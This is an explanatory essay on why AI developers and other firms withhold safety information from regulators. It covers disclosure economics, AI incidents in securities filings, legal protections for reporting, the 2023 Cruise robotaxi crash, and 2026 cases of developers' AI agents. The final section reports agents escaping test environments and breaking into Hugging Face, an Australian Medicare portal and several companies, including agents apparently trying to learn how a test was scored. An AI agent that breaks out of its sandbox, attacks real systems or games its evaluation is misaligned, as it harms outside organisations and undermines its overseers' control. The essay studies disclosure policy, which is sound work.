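# Why AI firms may withhold safety information from regulators, and how safe channels for sharing it could be designed

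## What regulators ask for and why firms may hold it back

Companies that train AI models learn about the dangers of those models before anyone else does. Their staff run the tests, keep the logs and take the first call when something goes wrong. A regulator, meaning a public body that can order, fine or sue a firm, knows mostly what the companies tell it, whether by choice or under a legal duty. And telling can be expensive. A frank account of a failure may turn up later in a lawsuit, in a rival's hands or in the case for a stricter law. The problem matters most with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. (Laws usually define them by the computing power they use and by their revenue.)

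One remedy is a safe channel, an arrangement that lets a firm give information to a public body or its delegate with stated limits on the consequences. The limits worth having depend on what the firm fears, which depends on what the regulator wants.

Safety information is whatever a firm knows about the dangers of its systems, and a regulator may want it in four forms. Evaluation results record how a model did on tests, such as whether it would help a user plan a cyberattack. A risk assessment is the firm's own judgement of how much harm the model could do and whether the precautions are good enough. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits set for it, and each law sets its own threshold for reporting. Access to the model lets outsiders check the firm's claims. Requests can be broad. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US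 consumer-protection and competition agency, demanded details of testing, monitoring and safeguards from seven chatbot developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as an AI agent trying and failing to leave its test environment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses. Separating near misses from events that caused harm helps when thinking about incentives, because a near miss has no victim to complain and is therefore much easier to keep quiet.

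The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is the ongoing, two-way exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, mostly before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened, and it usually exists because a law requires it. In incident response, the developer's technical, legal and security teams lead efforts to contain the event and recover from it in real time.

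A single flaw can lead to sharing, reporting and response. Suppose an engineer finds a phrase that bypasses a model's safeguards and warns colleagues at two other companies, which is sharing. A month later, a criminal uses the phrase to steal data. The firm has to notify an authority by a deadline, which is reporting, while its security team blocks the phrase and closes accounts, which is response.

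The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its advice deserves some caution. It wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, written with input from the firms that will have to report, and would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because organisations would then "rationally limit what they share", which is a fairly plain admission that its members would withhold information.

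The split between compulsory and voluntary channels also has support outside the industry. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining the two. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, suggested mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary ones for near misses and operational failures. However, firms could choose not to report near misses through a voluntary channel, and much of the early warning would come from those reports.

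### Why silence should not pay

One argument in economics implies that withholding shouldn't be much of a problem, because firms with good news will volunteer it and everyone will assume that the firms that stay silent have bad news.

In a simple example, five AI firms have safety scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each firm knows its own score and can prove it, but outsiders don't know which firm has which score. If every firm stays silent, outsiders treat each one as average, a 3. Firms 4 and 5 score higher than that, so they publish their results. The silent firms are now 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so firm 3 has a reason to publish too. Once it does, the remaining two average 1.5, so firm 2 also publishes. Only firm 1 is still silent, and outsiders can infer its score.

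Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) showed that full disclosure does not require competition. In his example, a monopolist sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. If the seller states that a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more. If the seller states nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Rational buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what they have heard, so the seller, expecting this, tells them everything. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached a similar result, also found in the paper's 1979 version, that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

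Grossman assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that anyone can check the statement afterwards, that the seller cannot lie, and that buyers know the seller has the information. All of these assumptions hold for a count of apples, but hardly any hold for an assessment of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If they all did, a government would need a law against lying but hardly any law compelling disclosure.

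Grossman considered goods whose quality is too costly to describe or verify. Sellers of these goods can offer a warranty instead. A car seller, for example, can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers distrust any seller who offers less than full cover. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be a promise to pay for any harm its model causes, but a firm that worries about lawsuits is unlikely to make that promise.

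### Where the argument fails

Disclosure usually costs something. Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost to the model in 1983 and found that firms then disclose only news above some threshold. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) restates the result as a threshold that rises with the cost.

Suppose publishing hurts each of the five firms as much as a 0.75-point drop in how safe outsiders think it is. Firms 5, 4 and 3 still publish in turn, but firm 2 stays silent because it would net only 1.25 by publishing, compared with the average of 1.5 it gets by staying silent with firm 1. If the harm rises to 1.75 points, only firm 5 publishes. Firm 4 would net 2.25 by publishing, less than the 2.5 average of the four silent firms. A reasonably safe firm can therefore end up silent alongside the least safe one, and outsiders can no longer tell them apart.

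Later work by Verrecchia, which Richardson also describes, found that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it hurts the firm more. This probably makes AI firms less candid, since people can argue for a long time about what a test result means.

In 1985, Ronald Dye described a different failure, which can arise when outsiders do not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose there are ten firms, two at each safety level from 1 to 5, and one of each pair has tested its model. The five untested firms, whose average safety is 3, are silent because they have nothing to publish. If the tested firms at levels 1 and 2 also stay silent, the average for the silent group falls to about 2.6, which is still higher than either firm's own level. The tested firm at level 3 gains by publishing, as do those at levels 4 and 5, so no other tested firm stays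 silent.

This seems to me-too easily to describe AI.

Outsiders rarely know which dangerous capabilities a developer has tested for, and a firm that expects a bad result can skip the test so that it has nothing to withhold.

People may also fail to judge silence harshly enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information and another had to act on what they saw. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld tracked what they believed the other player would do, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Many of the players receiving the information trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. In the five-firm story, if outsiders still treat a silent firm as a 2.5 after the best three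 have published, firms 1 and 2 both benefit from saying nothing.

The feedback condition matters for AI because a customer who never learns what a silent developer was hiding has no way to become more suspicious of silence. A regulator that deals with the same few firms every year is more likely to become suspicious, but only if it finds out often enough what they withheld.

### AI incidents in securities filings

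Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have to tell investors about serious risks, so their filings show roughly how much companies disclose under existing law. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports, and matched them to 21 listed US companies. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports each company filed in the 12 months after each incident.

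Companies specifically disclosed four of the incidents. For three more, the company reported a related legal consequence, such as an investigation, without clearly identifying the incident. Together, these seven make up 2.3% of the incidents. For another 278, the researchers found only general language about the same kind of technology or the same kind of harm, and for 22 they found nothing related. The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

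The seven disclosures mostly concerned money and legal proceedings. Zillow reported roughly $304 million in charges from winding down its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI, led to a disclosure of either kind.

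Companies need to disclose only what is material, roughly what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many of these incidents may not have been. Every incident in the sample was also already public enough to enter the database, so the result should not be read as 300 cover-ups. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search earnings calls, company websites or press releases outside the filings, and they do not conclude that any company broke the law. Their sample excludes private companies, including any frontier developer without a stock-market listing, and Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents.

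The count of seven is slightly uncertain. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three legal-consequence cases, and the researchers put the possible range at five to seven. A full reading of the filings for 40 of the remaining incidents found no missed disclosures, but a miss rate of up to about 7% is still possible. These uncertainties don't change the broad result. With the five companies that contributed the most incidents removed, 92.5% of the rest still had no substantive disclosure.

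The study does establish that a channel built for investors carries very little incident information, even about events that journalists have already covered. A general warning that AI products may cause harm is true, but it reveals almost nothing about what the firm knows. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, OReilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices these filings, specify which AI incidents count as material, with systematic model failures and major outages among its examples. That would help investors more than it would help a regulator who wants to hear about near misses, since those seldom move a share price.

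### Six reasons for reluctance

The most obvious reason is legal exposure, since a report can be used as evidence to fine a company or in an injured person's lawsuit. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that AI incident reporting could open the possibility of litigation. Jeanmarie replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements can show a court that it acted reasonably. That is true if the company fixed the problem, but if it reported a flaw and left it alone, the report helps show that it acted unreasonably. Careless disclosure is also risky. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete securities filings can lead to SEC enforcement, private suits or even criminal charges.

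A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. A good safety report may have to explain how the firm trained a model or how its safeguards work, which a competitor would like to know. This can worry a firm even if the regulator is careful, because someone else may be able to demand the report under a public-records law.

Firms may also withhold information to protect their reputation, since customers and investors may leave a company that admits to a failure but stay with a rival that had the same failure and kept quiet. Careful firms might still want reporting. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argued to Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. But the first firm to report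 would face the embarrassment, while the whole industry would share the benefit.

Firms may withhold safety information because they fear it will be used to justify stricter rules. A company that reports ten near misses may see them cited in support of a new licensing law. It may also look more dangerous than a competitor that reported none, even though the higher count could reflect more honest staff rather than a worse system.

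Sharing safety information creates a security risk because the information can leak. A useful report on a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, may contain enough detail for someone to repeat it, and each extra copy of the report is one more that could be stolen. This is a good reason to restrict who sees the technical details, but a weaker reason to tell no one. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when companies hide cybersecurity problems, only the attackers know about them.

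Competition law limits what rivals may agree on or tell each other. Two developers that compare unreleased capabilities, or agree to delay a product on safety grounds, may worry that a competition authority will see collusion. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum set up legal and technical measures to address competition concerns and protect intellectual property, and the agreement restricts recipients to listed safety and security uses. A confidential report from one firm to one regulator raises much less concern, unless the regulator passes the contents on to competitors.

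### A worked example

Put all of these costs into one number, R, the total cost to the firm of reporting an incident. Let C be the cost if the firm stays silent and someone exposes the incident later, and let q be the probability of that exposure. A firm that cares only about expected cost reports when

R < qC.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting costs a firm $20 million (R), exposure after staying silent costs it $100 million (C), and the probability of exposure is 0.1 (q). Silence then has an expected cost of $10 million, half the cost of reporting, so the firm stays silent. A safe channel that cuts R to $5 million would make reporting cheaper than silence. Better detection would have the same effect. If inspectors, journalists or whistleblowers raise q to 0.3, silence has an expected cost of $30 million, and the firm reports even if R is still $20 million. The two choices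 have equal expected costs when q equals R/C, which is 0.2 with the original figures.

The argument from silence would add a third term, the firm's loss when outsiders penalize silence itself. If customers marked a quiet firm down by $12 million, the expected cost of silence would be $22 million and the firm would report. The experiment by Jin and colleagues is a reason to think this loss is often small.

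The sum leaves out timing and repetition. Reporting costs money now, while exposure may come years later. At a 10% discount rate, a $100 million cost in five years is equivalent to about $62 million today, which makes silence look even cheaper. But hiding more incidents raises the risk of exposure. A firm that hides ten, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, has about a 65% chance that at least one comes out, and investigators who find one will probably look for more.

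The manager who decides whether to report may have different interests from the firm's, since they may lose a bonus over a report and have moved to another company by the time of any exposure. A firm can also avoid choosing between full disclosure and silence by filing a report that is accurate but nearly useless. Some firms will report because their staff think it is right, or because the firm wants help with the problem.

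The largest omission from the firm's calculation is the benefit to the public. If a report would let other developers prevent $300 million of harm, the firm's calculation stays the same because none of that money is its own. This is the basic case for making reporting compulsory. A legal duty with a penalty for breach raises C, the firm's loss if it is caught withholding information, but does little to raise q, the chance that it is caught. A duty to report events that nobody else can detect still depends on the firm's willingness to disclose them.

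### Three kinds of protection

Laws that try to lower R use protections that are easy to confuse. Imagine that a developer's AI agent escapes a test environment and deletes a customer's records. The developer admits in writing to the regulator that an engineer had warned about the weak barrier two months earlier. This admission is likely to cost the developer $20 million: $8 million in damages to the customer, a $5 million fine, and $7 million from lost business and exposed trade secrets.

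Confidentiality limits who may see the report. Suppose only the regulator and the injured customer may read it, so competitors and journalists never see it and the firm avoids the $7 million cost. The regulator can still use the admission to fine the firm, and the customer can still use it to sue. R falls to $13 million, but this is still more than the $10 million expected cost of silence, so the firm keeps quiet.

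A use limit bars people from using the report as evidence for enforcement or in a lawsuit, even if they are allowed to read it. If this is the report's only protection, anyone may read it and the firm still faces embarrassment. At best, R falls to $7 million and the firm reports. However, the protection usually covers only the report and not the underlying facts, so the engineer can still testify and the system logs can still be used as evidence. If such evidence would support half of the fine and damages anyway, R is $13.5 million and the firm stays silent.

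Penalty relief reduces or cancels the regulator's fine, but victims can still sue. It is one form of safe harbor, a rule that spares a party from a penalty or claim if that party meets stated conditions, such as reporting promptly and repairing the damage. Here, penalty relief removes $5 million, but the report is public and the customer uses it in court, so R is $15 million. Adding confidentiality lowers R to $8 million, which is low enough for the firm to report.

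Each protection has a drawback for people other than the developer. Confidentiality keeps other customers from learning that they may be exposed to the same fault. A use limit can deprive the injured customer of the best evidence in the case. Penalty relief leaves that evidence available but weakens the threat of punishment that was meant to make the developer careful.

Legal privilege and independent receivers can also protect a firm that reports. Legal privilege stops courts from forcing a party to hand over certain documents, so it can keep the customer's lawyers from seeing the report at all, whereas a use limit would let them read it but not rely on it. An independent receiver is a body that collects reports but has no power to punish the reporter. Sending the report there removes the immediate threat of a fine, as long as the receiver does not pass it to someone who can impose one.

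## Cruise and the 2023 pedestrian crash

Most of what outsiders know about how Cruise handled its worst crash comes from a document that legal privilege might have kept secret. Cruise was a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors. After the crash, the two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise staff had told the authorities. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. In January 2024 a judge at California's utilities commission ordered Cruise to hand over the findings, and Cruise (2024) released them publicly. They include internal messages and give an almost hour-by-hour record of how the company decided what to tell its regulators.

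### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi started to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at about 18.6 mph. Exponent, an engineering consultancy working for Cruise, concluded that the robotaxi may have had no way to avoid her and that a human driver probably wouldn't have avoided her either.

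The robotaxi then stopped for less than a tenth of a second and drove forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. Exponent traced this to a misclassified collision. Just before the impact, only her raised leg was in view of the car's lidar sensors, and the software logged a side collision instead of a frontal one. The car therefore tried to pull over, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map ruled that spot out. Exponent added that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

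### What Cruise knew by morning

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had apparently moved with the woman beneath it. The channel then had 77 employees in it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. Between those two discussions, a link to the full video, 45 seconds of footage from nine cameras, appeared in the channel. The video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but nobody had received a notification.

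Cruise was mostly worried about the press. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise had footage proving them wrong. One vice president wrote that the company was "under siege". Staff showed reporters a clip that ended at the moment of impact and told them that the robotaxi had come to a complete stop immediately afterwards. The people who drafted that statement shortly after midnight did not know it was false. By 6:45 a.m. the senior leaders knew, but they decided not to change the public account, and staff kept repeating the false statement to reporters well into the afternoon.

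### What the regulators heard

Cruise planned to brief each agency by playing the full video and answering questions, which staff described as letting the "video speak for itself".

The first regulator on the list was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. According to notes from Cruise's preparatory call, its deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "Biggest issue candidly". At the 10:30 a.m. meeting, Wood played the video from his home computer, and it kept freezing or blacking out. At least two people recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Afterwards, a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the picture had cut out before the car moved again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the complete file. Cruise sent the file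 at 1:40 p.m.

An hour after the NHTSA meeting began, Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise attendees remembered showing the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer did not resolve the disagreement. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, and Cruise did not upload the full video for the DMV until 13 October.

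A Cruise employee phoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, and followed approved talking points that left out the dragging. He says he offered to show the video, but the commission's analyst declared under oath that he did not. When the commission asked for information in writing, Cruise took the full 14 days to reply. It attached the video, but its written summary mentioned only that the car had pulled out of its lane.

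At 3:30 p.m. Cruise met San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, and this time the video worked. The officials asked to see it again, then asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present were watching the full video for the first time, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning". By contrast, Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) cites two people familiar with the video who thought the dragging was easy to miss. The accounts are compatible, since another employee at the meeting saw the car start again but not the dragging.

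### The written reports

Besides the briefings, Cruise had a legal duty to report the crash to NHTSA in writing. The agency's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that a human supervises. NHTSA's *Consent Order* describes the version in force in 2023. A company had to file a report within one calendar day of learning about a crash and update it on the tenth day. If the company later learned anything material, it had to file another update by the middle of the following month. On the form, NHTSA asked for a narrative covering "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation.

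Cruise gave this job to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging. Company policy required the deputy general counsel to approve his draft, and she had discussed the dragging in the preparatory call that morning. Several people edited the wording, but nobody pointed out that the draft left out the dragging, and Cruise submitted the report without it at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October.

For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the incident, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and filed a report stating that nothing had changed. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so. One company lawyer still thought the addition unnecessary because a recall notice would soon include the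 same information.

The order lets firms mark three entries as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds those entries from its public data but can read and act on them. Cruise could therefore have described the dragging to NHTSA and asked the agency not to publish the description. The confidentiality claim might have failed, because a car's visible movement on a public street does not seem to be a business secret.

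NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Since June of that year, firms have had five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and they must report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems only if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A longer deadline helps a company that is still working out what happened, but it would probably not have helped Cruise, whose ten-day report left out the same information as its one-day report.

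### Concealment or failure to volunteer

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what a regulated company owes the government and the public. It did not find that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead the regulators. Its best argument against a cover-up is that one would have made little sense, because Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it repeatedly to city officials, who were likely to talk to the state agencies.

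This is convincing about the plan Cruise took into the meetings, but less so about what happened when the plan failed. At least one lawyer knew that NHTSA had not seen the end of the video. Two interviewees said that a colleague had come out of the DMV meeting relieved, and one of them recalled the words "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Nobody contacted either agency that day to explain. Failing to correct a misunderstanding is different from planning one, but it is still deliberate if someone has noticed the misunderstanding and says nothing.

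Cruise deliberately withheld information about the dragging from the press. An employee described the senior leaders as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner", and when a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October about the dragging, Cruise did not answer. The head of communications argued that the company owed reporters nothing because it had told the regulators everything, but it had not.

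Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. Federal prosecutors reached a harsher conclusion. According to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This is hard to reconcile with a finding of honest confusion. However, a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and the prosecutors agreed that Cruise had tried to show the dragging on video and had handed over a copy the same day. Their case rested on the written report. Most plausibly, Cruise had no plan to hide the dragging from regulators, but people who knew about it left an incomplete account uncorrected for a month.

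### What silence cost

Quinn Emanuel, NHTSA and the Department of Justice document all but the last of these consequences. The last was an announcement by General Motors.

| Date | Consequence | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA it is pausing driverless operations in every market | |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall covering 950 driving systems | |
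| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces a 24% cut in staff | |
| 5 January 2024 | Cruise offers to settle with the utilities commission | $75,000 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA signs a consent order with two years of extra reporting | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a three-year deferred prosecution | $500,000 |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxi work | |

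Losing permission to operate cost Cruise more than the penalties did. The two federal penalties came to $2 million, which is not much for a company that had almost 4,000 employees. The utilities commission could have added up to $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024).

We can only infer how much of this Cruise would have avoided by being candid. The DMV suspended Cruise both for failing to disclose the pullover and because its cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. The safety concern would have existed even if Cruise had described everything on the first morning. The software fault would still have needed a recall, and the injured woman would still have had a claim. NHTSA would probably have investigated too, since its inquiry covered four incidents involving pedestrians, two of which it had found on social media.

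Candour would probably have spared Cruise the two federal penalties, the utilities commission's case and the other ground for suspension. It might also have shortened the suspension, because a regulator that distrusts a company's account of one crash has good reason to doubt its later assurances. At a meeting on 16 October, a DMV representative said that Cruise had "misled" the department, and a highway patrol official said the company had a duty to speak up without being asked. A plausible guess is that full disclosure would have led to a recall and perhaps a temporary suspension, a much better result for Cruise than what followed.

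When General Motors withdrew its funding from Cruise, it cited the time and money needed to expand and a more competitive market. Cruise might have lost that funding even without the omission, so it would be too much to blame the omission for the end of the business.

### Did Cruise calculate?

Under the earlier comparison of R with qC, Cruise should have disclosed the dragging, because q, the chance of exposure, was close to 1. The crash happened on a busy street, with bystanders and rescue workers around the car. An engineer noted that morning that anyone could work out the car's movement by comparing Cruise's footage with video already on social media. NHTSA had the complete file by the afternoon, and Forbes published a story about the dragging on 6 October. Exposure did Cruise nearly all the harm that disclosure would have caused, and also brought penalties for the omission.

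Cruise's withholding was partly calculated, mostly with the press in mind. The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories, and one interviewee said the leaders feared losing credibility if they edited a statement they had already agreed. Cruise also had reason to make a good impression on the DMV, whose director was due at its offices that same day to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet. Cruise's attitude to regulators probably mattered too. Talking points for a call with NHTSA on 13 October described the agency's preliminary investigations as "punitive means to gather information". Staff who see investigations that way have little reason to volunteer a fact that might start one.

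But much of the record describes people who could not have weighed the downsides of disclosure because they didn't know what there was to disclose. The paralegal is the clearest example. The chief legal officer said he was unaware of the dragging both before and immediately after the DMV meeting. Different employees attended different briefings, and nobody brought them together afterwards to compare what each agency had asked. Leaders disbanded the emergency response within a day. The chief executive later complained that he had received inconsistent reports about what the company had shared.

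Cruise as a whole had the information, but the people filling in the forms often did not, and those who had both the knowledge and the authority were focused on press coverage. This does not fit the simple model of a firm that knows a fact, weighs the consequences and then decides very well.

Even if a safe channel had offered confidentiality or relief from fines, the paralegal would still not have known that the car had moved. A form with a direct question about whether the vehicle moved after the impact might have prompted him to find out. It would also have required an explicit answer, and signing a false answer is much riskier than leaving a fact out. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every crash report. Each report would then be checked by someone who understands the car and someone who understands the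 reporting duty.

General Motors may have judged the risk of withholding information better than Cruise did because it had already paid a penalty for doing so. In 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million after failing to disclose a deadly defect to its regulator and customers, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. The Cruise documents don't show that this was why General Motors pushed for the corrected report, but it is a reasonable guess.

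### Why other companies keep crash data to themselves

Cruise withheld a single fact that it should have told its regulators. Autonomous-vehicle companies also rarely share their large stores of crash and near-crash recordings, which could help others build safer cars. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of these companies who work with such recordings every day. They asked how the employees manage and share the data, what gets in the way, and what arrangement they would prefer.

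One barrier to sharing data was that turning raw recordings into a useful collection of dangerous situations takes a lot of labour and expertise, and the result reveals how a company's machine-learning models and infrastructure work. Sharing is political even between teams in the same company. The other barrier was that the interviewees regarded knowledge of how to make autonomous vehicles safer as a private competitive advantage, not something the public should have. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that the lack of incentives matters more than the lack of tools for sharing.

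Twelve interviews cannot show how common these views are. The participants also worked with the data itself, so they could speak to its commercial value but perhaps knew less about how a legal department thinks about lawsuits. Still, their answers support the explanation that firms stay silent to protect trade secrets. They also point to another obstacle, the labour of preparing the data, which no limit on liability would reduce.

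The researchers suggest a shared virtual platform that would hold crash-prone road scenarios without the models that companies use to handle them. They also propose using universities as intermediaries and finding ways to offset the cost of preparing data. Cruise could have contributed a simulation of a person thrown from the next lane and landing low in front of the car, while keeping its collision-detection software private. Other developers could then have tested whether their own cars would remain stopped. The simulation would not have been enough for NHTSA, which also had to know what the Cruise car did next.

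## AI developers and the break-ins by their own agents in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers found that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. (An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step.) The developers had been training or testing the agents and had not meant them to attack real targets. Cruise had been under a federal order that specified what it had to report and by when, but no such order covered most of these break-ins, so each company largely chose whom to tell, when and how much.

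### Six events and their dates

The dates below show when each event happened, when the developer found out, when it told the people affected or a government, and when the public found out. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come mostly from government emails that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes day by day. The Google dates come from Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building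 Block of AI Governance* (2026).

| Event | Happened | Developer found out | Told those affected or a government | Became public | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent breaks into Medicare's statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
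| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July | Date unclear | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Date unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | May and August | Date unclear | Date unclear | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |

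The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The visa applications were incomplete forms that a model sent to a live State Department website instead of a practice copy, and the department processed none of them.

Each delay includes the time before the developer knew and the time it then waited to disclose. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 83 days after it happened, having taken up to 54 days to log it and at least 29 more to report it. Nearly all the delay with the Philadelphia tip came before Anthropic noticed anything. Google learned of its agents' break-ins from Irregular, the Israeli start-up that ran the test, and then kept them from the public for about seven weeks.

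Nearly all these detection dates come only from the developer or its contractor. This weakens the evidence, because a company that had withheld bad news would have a reason to claim it found out late.

### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testified before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October after Sam Altman, who runs the company, declined to appear. Kwon began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, but conceded that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI had apologised to Australians in a blog post the week before, and Kwon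 promised that it would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated.

Wanting to establish the facts first is a respectable reason to delay disclosure, since early accounts are often wrong. For example, OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the Hugging Face attack the day after connecting the attack to its agents. That account described agents trying to steal the answers to a test, but outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI also had to clarify a week later that the "pre-release" model in its statement had never been meant for release.

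But those errors did little visible harm, and OpenAI corrected one of them in an update to the same page. Waiting had a more concrete consequence in Australia. The Medicare portal stayed online for more than a month after OpenAI had logged the break-in, with a security flaw that OpenAI knew about and the government did not. OpenAI could have warned the government about the flaw before working out why its agent had exploited it.

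A general preference for complete facts also does not easily explain why OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day but took at least 29 days to tell Australia. The chance of exposure, q in the earlier formula, explains more. Hugging Face had found the attack and announced it before OpenAI made contact, so silence was unlikely to keep OpenAI's role hidden. At the Australian hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. But a company that cared only about expected cost would then not have sent the email. OpenAI may have feared that someone would find out anyway, or its staff may have thought that they owed Australia a warning.

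Google had different reasons for keeping the Gemini break-ins from the public. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not regard them as misalignment, the term for an AI system acting against its developer's intentions, because Gemini stopped once it identified the systems it had entered as real. Google also thought public disclosure was unnecessary because no harm had been done. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to find and report security flaws. The comparison is weak because the three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws in their systems.

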